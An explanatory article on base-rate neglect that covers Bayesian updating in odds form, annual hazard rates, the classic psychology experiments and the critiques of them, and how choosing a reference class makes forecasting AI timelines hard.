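# Base-rate neglect in forecasts of rare events and of AI timelines

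## How a base rate enters a forecast

Base-rate neglect is the habit of judging how likely something is from the details of the case at hand while giving too little weight to how often such things happen. A doctor makes this error when she reads a positive test result and forgets how rare the disease is. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the modern study of it in the early 1970s. The error does the most damage when the event is rare, so it comes up in the dispute over when AI will transform the world. Some people say that forecasts of an early date ignore how seldom such transformations happen, and others reply that the evidence from current AI outweighs any such record.

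A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a stated group of cases or span of time. The group of past cases that supplies it is the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this kind of information distributional and called evidence about the particular case singular. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and distributional information about the sales of earlier novels. Kahneman and Tversky thought that the tendency to underweight or ignore distributional information was "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

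The outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, and the inside view is one based on the details and causes of the case at hand. The distinction grew out of a 1970s textbook project that Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. His team had spent about a year on a school curriculum in judgment and decision making when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Fox already knew this when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it was among the optimistic ones. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

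Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this instance a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. His general argument is that a forecaster should start with a baseline prediction, the one they would make knowing only the reference class, and then adjust it for the details of the case. Bayes' rule determines how large the adjustment should be.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior probability, or prior, is the probability a forecaster gives an outcome before considering the evidence about the particular case. The posterior probability, or posterior, is the probability she should give it afterwards. She gets from the prior to the posterior by using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome will occur than if it will not.

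The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines them, are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance. Bayes' rule is then one multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) illustrate base-rate neglect in *Mental Models and Learning* with a medical test, and they used the same numbers in an experiment. A disease affects 15% of the population. The test comes back positive for 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who don't. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is sick, many people, including some doctors, answer 80%.

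The prior odds are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 60 to 85, and 60 out of 145 is 41%. The same result comes out of a head count. Among 1,000 people, 150 are sick and 120 of them test positive; 850 are healthy and 170 of them test positive. That makes 290 positive results, and 120 of those people are sick. (Counts of this sort, which keep the base rate in view, are natural frequencies.)

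The 80% figure is the share of sick people who test positive, not the chance that someone who tests positive is sick. Bayes' rule would give 80% for that chance if the prior odds were 1 to 1, so someone who ignores the prior has unknowingly assumed a prior of 50%.

If the disease affects 1% of the population and the test is unchanged, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 4 to 99, and the probability that someone who tests positive is sick is about 4%. Out of 1,000 people, 8 sick people and 198 healthy ones test positive. Someone who ignores the prior still says 80%, because she considers only the test. Her answer is now about twenty times the correct probability, up from about twice at a prevalence of 15%.

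Base-rate neglect can be partial. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model it by raising the prior to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. An α of 1 is correct updating, an α of 0 is complete neglect, and a value in between gives the prior some weight but too little. The table applies their formula to a positive result on the same test.

| Base rate | Correct answer | Prior at half weight (α = 0.5) | Prior ignored (α = 0) |
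|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41% | 63% | 80% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 29% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% | 80% |

Even the half-weight forecaster's estimate is about 28 times too high in the bottom row, because the same neglect of the base rate produces a larger error as the event gets rarer. For very common outcomes, it makes estimates too low. If 99% of people had the condition, a positive test should leave a person slightly more than 99% sure, yet someone who ignores the prior would drop to 80%. Benjamin and colleagues treat this as a general feature of the bias, which can make people less confident in a hypothesis after they see evidence for it.

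Strong evidence can still leave a rare event improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a population in which 3% use heroin and a drug test that catches 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. A positive result raises the probability that a randomly chosen person is a user from 3% to 22.7%, more than sevenfold, but that person is still probably not a user. According to the supplement, the fallacy lies in confusing how much the evidence changes a probability with the resulting probability.

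Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Raising a 1% prior to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 99, whereas a 15% prior needs less than 6. Several weaker pieces of evidence can together supply that ratio, since their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if their errors are independent. Four positive results from independent tests of the kind above would lift a 1% prior to 72%, but if all four results came from the same laboratory mistake, they would count for no more than one.

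### From a yearly chance to a chance by a given date

For events that may happen at any time, the base rate is usually a rate per year. The annual hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For example, USGS's *100-Year flood* (2010) defines a "100-year flood" as one with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. The name confuses people, who tend to think it means that such floods come once every 100 years.

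The chance that an event happens at least once in several years is one minus the product of the chances that it does *not* happen in each year. If the annual hazard *h* stays the same for *n* years, this is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance is 9.6% over 10 years and 22% over 25. Over 30 years, the life of a typical mortgage, it is 26%, the figure given in First Street's *Flood Factor probabilities*. Adding up the annual chances is accurate enough over a decade, but over a century it gives 100% when the true figure is 63%.

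The formula makes the strong assumption that the hazard is constant. If the hazard changes, each year needs its own figure. For example, an annual hazard of 1% for five years and 5% for the next five gives a 26% chance over the decade, almost three times the 9.6% from a steady 1%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the past frequency of an event but disagree widely about the next ten years, because one of them thinks conditions have changed.

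### Frequencies, priors and the assumption of no change

Forecasters often use "base rate" to mean the observed frequency of past events, a prior belief about the case at hand, or a default assumption that nothing will change. These meanings need to be kept separate.

A frequency can sometimes be used directly as a prior. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random from it has a 5% chance of having red hair. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Beck contrasts this with a hypothetical record in which North Korea has tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last 50 years. He argues that 5% may be a sensible starting point for next year, but that a missile test results from political decisions and has no inherent 5% probability. A forecaster who uses the frequency as a prior is judging that next year will resemble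 those 50 years.

The gap between an event's past frequency and a sensible base rate is widest when the count is zero. Beck notes that annual inflation never passed 5% in the 30 years before the Covid-19 pandemic, but that a base rate of 0% is rarely sensible. Davidson (2021) likewise argues in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else about it, should not be certain that it will rise tomorrow. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could ever change a prior of exactly zero, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

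A person can also have a prior that isn't based on a count. For Kahneman and Tversky, information is distributional because of the kind of data it is, while a belief is a prior because it comes before the next piece of evidence. Benjamin and colleagues accordingly apply their model to all prior beliefs, whether or not they come from population statistics. So a person can neglect her prior even when no statistics are available.

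Assuming no change is a shortcut, and its reliability depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. At a hazard of 1% a year, "it won't happen this year" is right 99 times in 100, but over 69 years the event is more likely than not. The assumption is also ambiguous about what stays the same. One forecaster may assume that AI systems will remain as they are, and another that they will keep improving at the present pace, which leads to opposite forecasts. In a passage that Beck quotes, Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo classify extrapolating current trends as part of the inside view. Beck warns that forecasters now often present it as the outside view, which gives it an authority that belongs to counts of past cases.

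### What an AI timeline is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Sources define it differently, and the differences can change the forecast date. Davidson requires that the AI do the work at no greater cost than a human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems of 2025 fell short of that standard, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities, because they had serious gaps, including in long-term memory. Yet a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that frontier AI already counted as AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable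 Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not general. A forecast of AGI is hard to use or score unless its author specifies the definition.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The threshold for this term also varies. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) looks for AI that, for example, could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A system might meet some definition of AGI years before anything on that scale happened.

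An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. People usually state it cumulatively, as the chance of arrival by some year, so annual hazards must be converted before they can be compared with it. A single year conveys little of the distribution. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a well-known proponent of short timelines, who forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he puts only 27% on arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median, for transformative AI, is 2038, with about a 1 in 5 chance in the next five years. Spread evenly over those years, that chance is an annual hazard of 4.4%, which can be compared with a historical rate.

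It is difficult to choose a historical rate for AGI in the demanding sense or for transformative AI, because neither has happened before and the observed frequency of zero cannot serve as the prior. Kahneman and Tversky described some prediction problems as essentially unique, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and thought that the expert had only singular information to go on in such cases. Davidson instead borrows a prior from broader classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The choice of class is open to dispute and can greatly change the forecast, because a small absolute change in the prior for a rare event is a large proportional one. Moving from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the prior odds by about ten, and the posterior odds by the same factor. An accusation of base-rate neglect is simple to settle for a disease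 with a known prevalence, but for a first-ever event the accuser must first defend a base rate.

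## Experiments in which people ignore the prior probability

To demonstrate base-rate neglect, an experimenter needs a case in which nobody disputes the base rate. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) used occupations and fields of study. People know roughly how common these are and also have firm ideas about what a typical engineer or librarian is like. Kahneman and Tversky set up their experiments so that the base rates and the stereotypes pointed to different answers.

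### Tom W.

The first experiment had three groups. In the first, 69 people estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. In the second, 65 people read a sketch of a student called Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative young man who liked order, corny puns and science fiction and had little feeling for other people. They ranked the nine fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. In the third, 114 graduate students in psychology read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They were also told that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using projective tests (personality tests based on responses to ambiguous material, such as inkblots).

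The table gives the results for five of the nine fields. A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

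Across all nine fields, judged likelihood had a correlation of .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated base rate. The second correlation was negative because the sketch of Tom happened to fit small fields, so anyone who ranked by similarity would put those fields near the top. In a second experiment with five other sketches, the correlation with similarity was high for all five, while the correlation with the base rate ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the best-fitting field was small or large.

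More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, which had about three times as many students. This would be consistent with Bayes' rule if the sketch was at least three times as likely to describe a computer science student as a humanities or education student. But the psychology students doubted that such sketches were accurate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them how often predictions from projective tests would pick the right field out of nine, the median answer was 23%. By the first group's estimates, always guessing humanities and education without reading a sketch would be right 20% of the time. So the psychology students ranked the fields almost entirely by the sketch, even though they expected such sketches to improve predictions only slightly.

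The second experiment tested directly whether people rely more on the base rate when their evidence is worse, as Bayes' rule requires. Kahneman and Tversky told 55 people that predictions from sketches of this kind were right 55% of the time, and told another 50 people that they were right 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, giving their first choice a 56% chance of being right on average, compared with 70% in the first group. But their rankings were not significantly closer to the base rates.

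The participants then ranked the fields for a student called Don, about whom they knew only that he was a first-year graduate student. This time the correlation with the base rates was .74. So they had already known the base rates, and they used them when they had no other information.

### Engineers and lawyers

In the next experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates, which people in the earlier experiments had to supply from memory. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and judged the probability that each man was an engineer (or, in half the cases, a lawyer). One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who had no interest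 in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Kahneman and Tversky offered a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

There is no obvious way to say how strongly a love of mathematical puzzles suggests an engineer, but the design makes this unnecessary. Both groups read the same description of Jack, so the likelihood ratio is the same for both and cancels when one group's posterior odds are divided by the other's. Only the ratio of the prior odds remains:

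**(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44**

For every description, the odds that the man is an engineer should therefore be 5.44 times as high in the group told there were 70 engineers. If people in the other group say 50%, people in this group should say 84%.

Over the five descriptions, the average answer was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. The difference was statistically significant, so the neglect was not quite complete. A rough calculation shows how close it came. Averages of 50% and 55% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of about 1.2. In the formula of Benjamin and colleagues, where an α of 1 is correct updating and an α of 0 is complete neglect, that gives an α of about 0.12. (This treats the group averages as if they were one person's answers, so it is only approximate.)

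One of the five descriptions was deliberately written to give no clue to the man's profession. Dick was 30 years old, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. This fits an engineer as well as a lawyer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the right answer is the base rate, 30% or 70% depending on the group. The median answer was 50% in both groups. But when the same people judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% and 70%.

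The 50% answer for Dick only makes sense if people set the base rate aside once they had a description to consider. They hadn't misunderstood the base rate, because they used it correctly for the man with no description. Overestimating how informative the description was can't explain the answer either, because that would push estimates too far in whichever direction the description pointed, and Dick's pointed in neither.

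### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people neglect base rates because they judge probability by representativeness, or how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, illustrate this with Steve, a shy, helpful and tidy man with a passion for detail, who seems more likely to be a librarian than a farmer. There are many more farmers than librarians, which should count heavily against that answer, but the number of farmers doesn't affect how much Steve resembles a librarian. People who judge probability by resemblance will therefore leave out the base rate without deciding to ignore it.

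Representativeness would also explain the 50% estimate, since Dick resembles an engineer about as much as he resembles a lawyer. It would explain why people failed to adjust for poor evidence as well, because a sketch resembles the typical computer science student equally whether or not its author was reliable.

Kahneman and Tversky also claimed that people will wrongly predict rare events and extreme values when these are representative. The rankings for Tom W. fit the claim about rare events. People ranked library science, which had an estimated 3% of graduate students, well above humanities and education, which had an estimated 20%.

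Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grade averages from percentile scores. One group believed the scores were percentile ranks for the grades themselves. Another believed they came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's score could vary considerably with mood and sleep. Predictions from an unreliable score should be closer to the average, because an exceptional score may be partly luck. But the second group's predictions were about as spread out as the first's, with a standard deviation of 0.87 grade points compared with 0.91. A third group, which believed the scores measured sense of humour, made more moderate predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.69, though Kahneman and Tversky thought these were still not moderate enough.

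These experiments did not test very rare events, such as those with a probability of one in a thousand. The rarest category was a field with 3% of students, and the lowest base rate that Kahneman and Tversky told participants was 30%. They expected extreme priors to have some effect even when people had clear stereotypes. They also expected people to use the base rate when the outcome is a cutoff on a scale. For example, people have no stereotype of a student who wins a fellowship, but the number of fellowships gives them an idea of how good a student must be to get one. A vivid description that fits a very rare event could plausibly lead someone to predict it, but these experiments don't show how large the error would be.

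Resemblance seems to affect people's confidence as well as their predictions. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict grades from two pairs of aptitude tests and told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well. Scores were highly correlated in one pair and uncorrelated in the other. The uncorrelated pair allows better predictions because its second test adds more new information. But people were more confident when they used the correlated pair. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that consistent scores look more representative of a particular grade. A forecaster could make the same mistake when several pieces of evidence agree because they share a source.

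These studies are now more than fifty years old, and most of the participants were volunteers whom Kahneman and Tversky recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, plan to repeat seven of them with 800 participants from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, announced that the plan had passed peer review, which in this format happens before the researchers collect data. No results appear to have been published yet. The draft's results section uses a randomized dataset as a placeholder, so its numbers are not findings.

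Any eventual results may also be hard to interpret. Each participant will complete all of the studies, and in the reviews that Rahal published with the decision, Naseem Dillman-Hasso worried that practice on the earlier problems would weaken the bias on the later ones. Prolific's participants also already have a lot of experience with psychology experiments. In one of Dillman-Hasso's own samples, the median participant had completed 1,719 studies on the platform. Another reviewer, Peter White, suggested analyzing separately the first study that each person sees. That would remove the effect of practice within the experiment, but not the effect of participants' earlier experience.

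### The taxicab problem

The experiments with personality sketches set a detailed description of a person against a dry statistic. Some critics suspected that this contrast, not a general difficulty with priors, made people ignore the base rate. The taxicab problem, which the same two psychologists devised in 1972, has no personality sketch. *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, reproduces it. A city has two cab companies, Blue with 85% of the cabs and Green with the other 15%. After a hit-and-run one night, a witness said that the cab responsible was Green. The court tested the witness under similar conditions and found that he named the right colour 80% of the time. Participants have to estimate the probability that the cab was Green.

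If the two companies' cabs are equally likely to cause accidents, the calculation is the same as for the medical test with a disease prevalence of 15%, and the answer is again 41%. The cab was therefore probably Blue, despite the witness's testimony. Participants most often answer 80%, which is also the median response.

So people neglect base rates even when both pieces of information are plain percentages. This is harder to explain by resemblance to a stereotype, since nobody has a stereotype of a Green cab in a hit-and-run. A simpler possibility is that people take the witness's reliability as the answer.

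In the taxicab problem, people who repeat the witness's accuracy and people who assume even prior odds both answer 80%, so the two mistakes can't be told apart. They lead to different answers in a standard problem about mammography. Of the women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Someone who took account of false positives but ignored the base rate, by assuming even prior odds, would say 89%. Someone who ignored both and repeated the test's detection rate would say 80%.

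How often people make such errors also depends on how a problem presents its information, as the psychologists Jonathan Koehler and Gerd Gigerenzer later stressed.

### Whether higher stakes help

Participants in these experiments usually had little to gain from a correct answer, and economists have long suspected that people would get such problems right if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses that were very large by local standards. For a correct answer, some students could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal payment for a laboratory experiment. Others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers tested several biases, using the mammography problem and a similar one about car accidents for base-rate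 neglect. They counted an answer to these problems as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the right one.

The students tried harder for the larger bonus. On the base-rate problems stated in percentages, they spent an average of about seven and a half minutes per question, compared with about five for the normal bonus. But the share of correct answers was 11% with the normal bonus and slightly lower with the larger one, a difference easily explained by chance. Enke and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 4 percentage points.

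The researchers also stated the problems as counts of people, with a diagram. Students did better on this version, with 25% correct at the normal bonus. The larger bonus raised that by 7.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data were also compatible with an improvement of up to 18 points, so it is unclear from this experiment whether high stakes help on this version.

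The findings surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, mostly professional researchers in experimental economics, to predict the results. On average, they expected the large bonus to improve performance across all the tasks by about 25% compared with the normal one.

The larger bonus did help on one kind of question, raising the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points. In one example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10, but they can discover that this is wrong by checking the sum. Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people overrule a hasty answer, but that harder problems require the right way of looking at them, which effort alone doesn't supply. A student who doesn't see that the 1% matters can think longer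 about the 80% and still get the answer wrong. The students were also fairly confident in their answers to the base-rate problems, rating their confidence at 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7.

The participants were students, so the results don't show how often doctors misread a mammogram. Doctors have medical training, see many patients, and may sometimes find out whether a diagnosis was right, so experience might correct the error.

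### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Esponda and colleagues tested whether people learn to use the base rate when they can see how often they are wrong. They used the numbers from the taxicab problem in a neutral setting. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes and 85 were failures, and a test identified each kind correctly 80% of the time. The computer drew a project at random, and participants stated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative. They then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. They did this for 200 rounds, with a record of all past outcomes on the screen.

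In the first round, 56% of the 64 participants gave the answers that complete neglect would produce, and fewer than 5% gave the correct ones. The average answer after a positive test fell from 64% in the first round to 54% by round 200, while the correct answer was 41%. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first 100 rounds. So on average, participants still thought that a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than to fail, although they had seen most such projects fail.

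To find out how much people could learn from the outcomes alone, Esponda and colleagues ran the experiment with another 64 people and told them neither the share of successes nor the accuracy of the test. These people could only guess at first, but by round 200 their average answer was 46%, which was closer to the truth than the average answer of people who had been told both figures. The table shows these results and those of three other versions.

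| What participants received | Average answer after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Base rate, test accuracy and outcomes | 54% |
| Outcomes only | 46% |
| Base rate, test accuracy and outcomes, plus a message that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Base rate and test accuracy, with outcomes in a running summary | 44% |
| Outcomes only, in a running summary | 41% |
| *Correct answer* | *41%* |

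The people who began with complete neglect account for the difference between the first two rows. Without them, the participants who knew the base rate did about as well as those who didn't. Those who began with complete neglect could learn from the outcomes about as well as the others once they had a reason to doubt their first answer. In the third row, where the computer told participants after the first round that their answers were wrong, they reached an average of 45%, not significantly different from the others' 41%.

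Esponda and colleagues conclude that the problem is confidence in a wrong mental model of the situation. Someone who reads that the test is 80% accurate and concludes that a positive result means an 80% chance of success thinks she has solved the problem. Someone without the figures knows that she has no answer yet, so she has to watch what happens.

Confidence can block learning in two ways: people may give new evidence too little weight, or they may not look at it closely in the first place. The researchers used a simple learning model to separate the two. In the model, a person's current answer is a weighted average of her first answer and the frequency that she has observed. The weight on her first answer is

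**η ÷ (η + σn)**

where *n* is the number of relevant outcomes so far. The strength of her initial belief is η, measured as the number of observations it would take to match it, and σ is the share of the outcomes that she effectively takes in. For answers after a positive test, the researchers estimated η at 4.2 for people who knew the base rate and accuracy and at 2.2 for people who did not. Their estimates of σ were 0.10 and 0.18. By round 200 an average participant had seen 59 positive tests. On these estimates, people with the figures would still be giving their first answer a weight of about 42%, compared with 17% for people without them. Most of that gap would close if both groups took in the same share of the outcomes, so inattention matters a great deal in the long run.

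Another version of the experiment measured attention more directly. It let participants fix their answers at any point, after which the computer repeated those answers in every remaining round. Participants who fixed their answers could not leave early. Among people who knew the base rate and accuracy, only half chose to see more than 20 rounds of outcomes, and 4% saw all 200. Among people who didn't know them, 94% went past 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. Some of those who stopped early may have had good reason to, since people who know how to use the figures need the outcomes less. But those who began by ignoring the base rate completely also stopped early, and their answers were worse as a result.

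A running summary of the outcomes helped both groups, as the table shows. It displayed, for example, how many projects with a positive test had succeeded, so participants did not have to work this out from a long list. This is much better feedback than a forecaster of rare events can expect. The participants faced the same problem 200 times and learned the outcome at once, whereas someone forecasting a first-ever event has no earlier outcomes of that event to summarise.

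Participants' learning carried over only partly to a new problem. At the end of the main experiment, after participants had seen a summary of the outcomes, Esponda and colleagues gave everyone a problem in which 95% of projects succeeded and the test was 85% accurate. About 25% of those who had known the original figures ignored the base rate completely, compared with 47% of those who had worked only from outcomes. Being wrong about a base rate had evidently taught some people to take base rates into account, while the others had learned only the right answer to one problem. Even in the group that did better, the average estimate of the chance of success after a negative test was 41%, when the correct answer was 77%.

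## When people use base rates and when they rely on them too much

People use base rates to some extent even in the experiments that made base-rate neglect famous. In the engineers and lawyers study, the stated proportions shifted people's answers a little. Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates, and that how much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how it presents the information. People rely on base rates more when they have learned them implicitly, when the problem allows them to think in counts, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case.

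Koehler also questioned the standard researchers had used to identify errors. Bayes' rule gives a single right answer only if its assumptions hold. In the taxicab problem, for example, the answer of 41% assumes that both companies' cabs are equally likely to have accidents and that the witness was as accurate on the night of the accident as in the court's test. A participant who doubts either assumption has a reason to answer differently. Koehler added that people can sometimes ignore a base rate without losing accuracy, because their other information already reflects it.

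Koehler's article appeared with replies from other researchers. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) called his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. *How are base rates used?* (1996) agreed that people use base rates to varying degrees, but argued that only controlled experiments could show how. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) suggested that the fallacy may be undefined outside the laboratory, where nobody labels one fact as the base rate and another as the evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) that Koehler had paid too little attention to the difference between requiring people to adopt a base rate as their probability and merely permitting it.

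The objections about assumptions are weak against the engineers and lawyers study, because the experimenters stated the proportions and told people that the descriptions were drawn at random. They are much stronger when people disagree about which base rate applies. The two sides are closer on the empirical question than they sound. When an answer moves part of the way towards the base rate, one researcher says the person used the base rate and another says they neglected it, so it is more helpful to ask what makes people move further.

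### Base rates that seem relevant

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) proposed that people ignore a base rate because they think it is irrelevant. She wrote roughly 45 problems and gave them to about 1,500 people, mostly Hebrew University applicants who answered them as part of the entrance exam.

She first ruled out some simpler explanations, including that people are swayed by a witness or by a vivid description of a person. Her suicide problem has neither. She told people that in a certain age group 80% are married and 20% are single, and that the suicide rate is three times as high among the single people. She then asked how many of 100 suicides were single people. The prior odds are 20 to 80 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the answer is about 43. The median answer was 75, which would be right if there were as many single people as married ones.

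Another possible explanation was that people can't combine two uncertain pieces of information. To test this, Bar-Hillel added a second witness to the taxicab problem. One witness, who was right 80% of the time, said the cab was Green, and the other, who was right 70% of the time, said it was Blue. The correct probability that the cab was Green is 23%. All but one of the 27 participants answered between 50% and 60%, and about half said 55%, midway between the 80% and 30% that the witnesses imply separately. So they combined the witnesses by averaging them, but still left out the base rate.

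Her own explanation was that people rank information by how relevant it seems and rely mainly on whatever ranks highest. They combine two items only if the two seem about equally relevant. A fact about the particular case usually seems more relevant than a general one, and a fact that helps cause the outcome seems more relevant than a mere statistic.

To test this, Bar-Hillel kept the numbers of the taxicab problem but gave the base rate a causal interpretation. A pumping station has two motors, one of which caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right in four cases out of five identifies the other motor as the cause. People can infer from the 85% that the first motor is in worse condition. The median estimate of the probability that the device was right fell to 40%, almost exactly the correct 41%.

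She then made the evidence seem less relevant instead. In this version, the victim of the taxi accident didn't see the cab but heard an intercom, and 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have intercoms. The median answer was 48%.

These medians make people look more accurate than they were. Individual answers varied widely, and the most common answer to the motor problem was 15%, the base rate alone. The motor problem was one of five with a causal base rate and the same numbers. Their medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and in three the most common answer was still 80%. A causal story therefore makes people more likely to use a base rate, but it doesn't reliably lead them to the right answer.

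Other psychologists reached similar conclusions around the same time. Bar-Hillel cites Icek Ajzen, who found that people used base rates when these appeared to cause the outcome and proposed that they rely on a "causality heuristic". Tversky and Kahneman wrote a causal version of the taxicab problem, in which the two companies have the same number of cabs but one company's cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. People give the base rate more weight in that version, although the arithmetic is the same. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the journal article that followed the 1977 report, concludes that people combine base rates with other information when both seem equally relevant to the case.

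A statistic can also seem more relevant than it is. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, 80% of adults say they dream and 20% say they never do. In close to 70% of married couples, both partners dream or neither does. People were told that Mrs. X doesn't dream and asked how likely it was that her husband doesn't either. Their median answer was 70%. But if people married at random, 68% of couples would match anyway (64% with two dreamers and 4% with none). Knowing that Mrs. X doesn't dream therefore doesn't help predict whether her husband does, and the correct answer is 20%. People used the base rate for couples instead of the one for individuals because it seemed to fit the case better.

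### Learning from experience and from counts

People may give more weight to base rates they learn from experience than to figures they read. The experiment by Esponda and colleagues partly supports this, because participants who saw only outcomes ended up closer to the correct answer than those who had also read the base rate.

But experience doesn't always help. *Base-rate neglect based on base-rates in experience-based contingency learning* describes work by Goodie and Fantino, who had people learn from repeated trials which option to choose after each cue. People neglected the base rates when the cues resembled the options. Later experiments produced a similar error even when the cues didn't resemble the options. After the more common cue, people leaned towards the option that had been correct more often, and after the rarer cue, towards the one that had been correct less often. They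 had evidently noticed which cues and outcomes were common and which were rare, but they matched common with common and rare with rare instead of working out how well each cue predicted the outcome.

Counts are a more dependable way to help people use base rates. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a reply to Koehler, Gigerenzer recalls driving to an HIV test he needed for an American green card. He knew that about 0.02% of German men had the virus, that the test detected 99% of infections, and that it gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected men. He couldn't apply Bayes' rule to these percentages while driving, so he imagined 10,000 men. Two would have the virus and would almost certainly test positive. Of the other 9,998, about 50 would also test positive. So only 2 of the 52 positive results, or about 4%, would be correct.

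The calculation is easier because it needs only two numbers. If *a* is the number of people who test positive and have the virus, and *b* is the number who test positive and don't, the answer is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Both counts already reflect how rare the virus is, so nobody has to remember to include the base rate. This works only if the counts come from one population. "99 out of 100 infected men test positive, and 5 out of 1,000 uninfected men do" also uses counts, but it leaves out the base rate.

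In an experiment that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1995, people given natural frequencies reached the exact answer by Bayesian reasoning about half the time. People usually do much worse with percentages. *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, a forum post about this research, mentions a replication in which 12% of participants solved a similar problem about a rare disease.

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued more broadly from such results that most of the supposed errors don't violate probability theory. For a frequentist such as the mathematician Richard von Mises, a probability is a long-run frequency, so speaking of the probability of a single event makes no sense. On that view, an experimenter can't use a frequency to show that someone's confidence about one taxicab is wrong.

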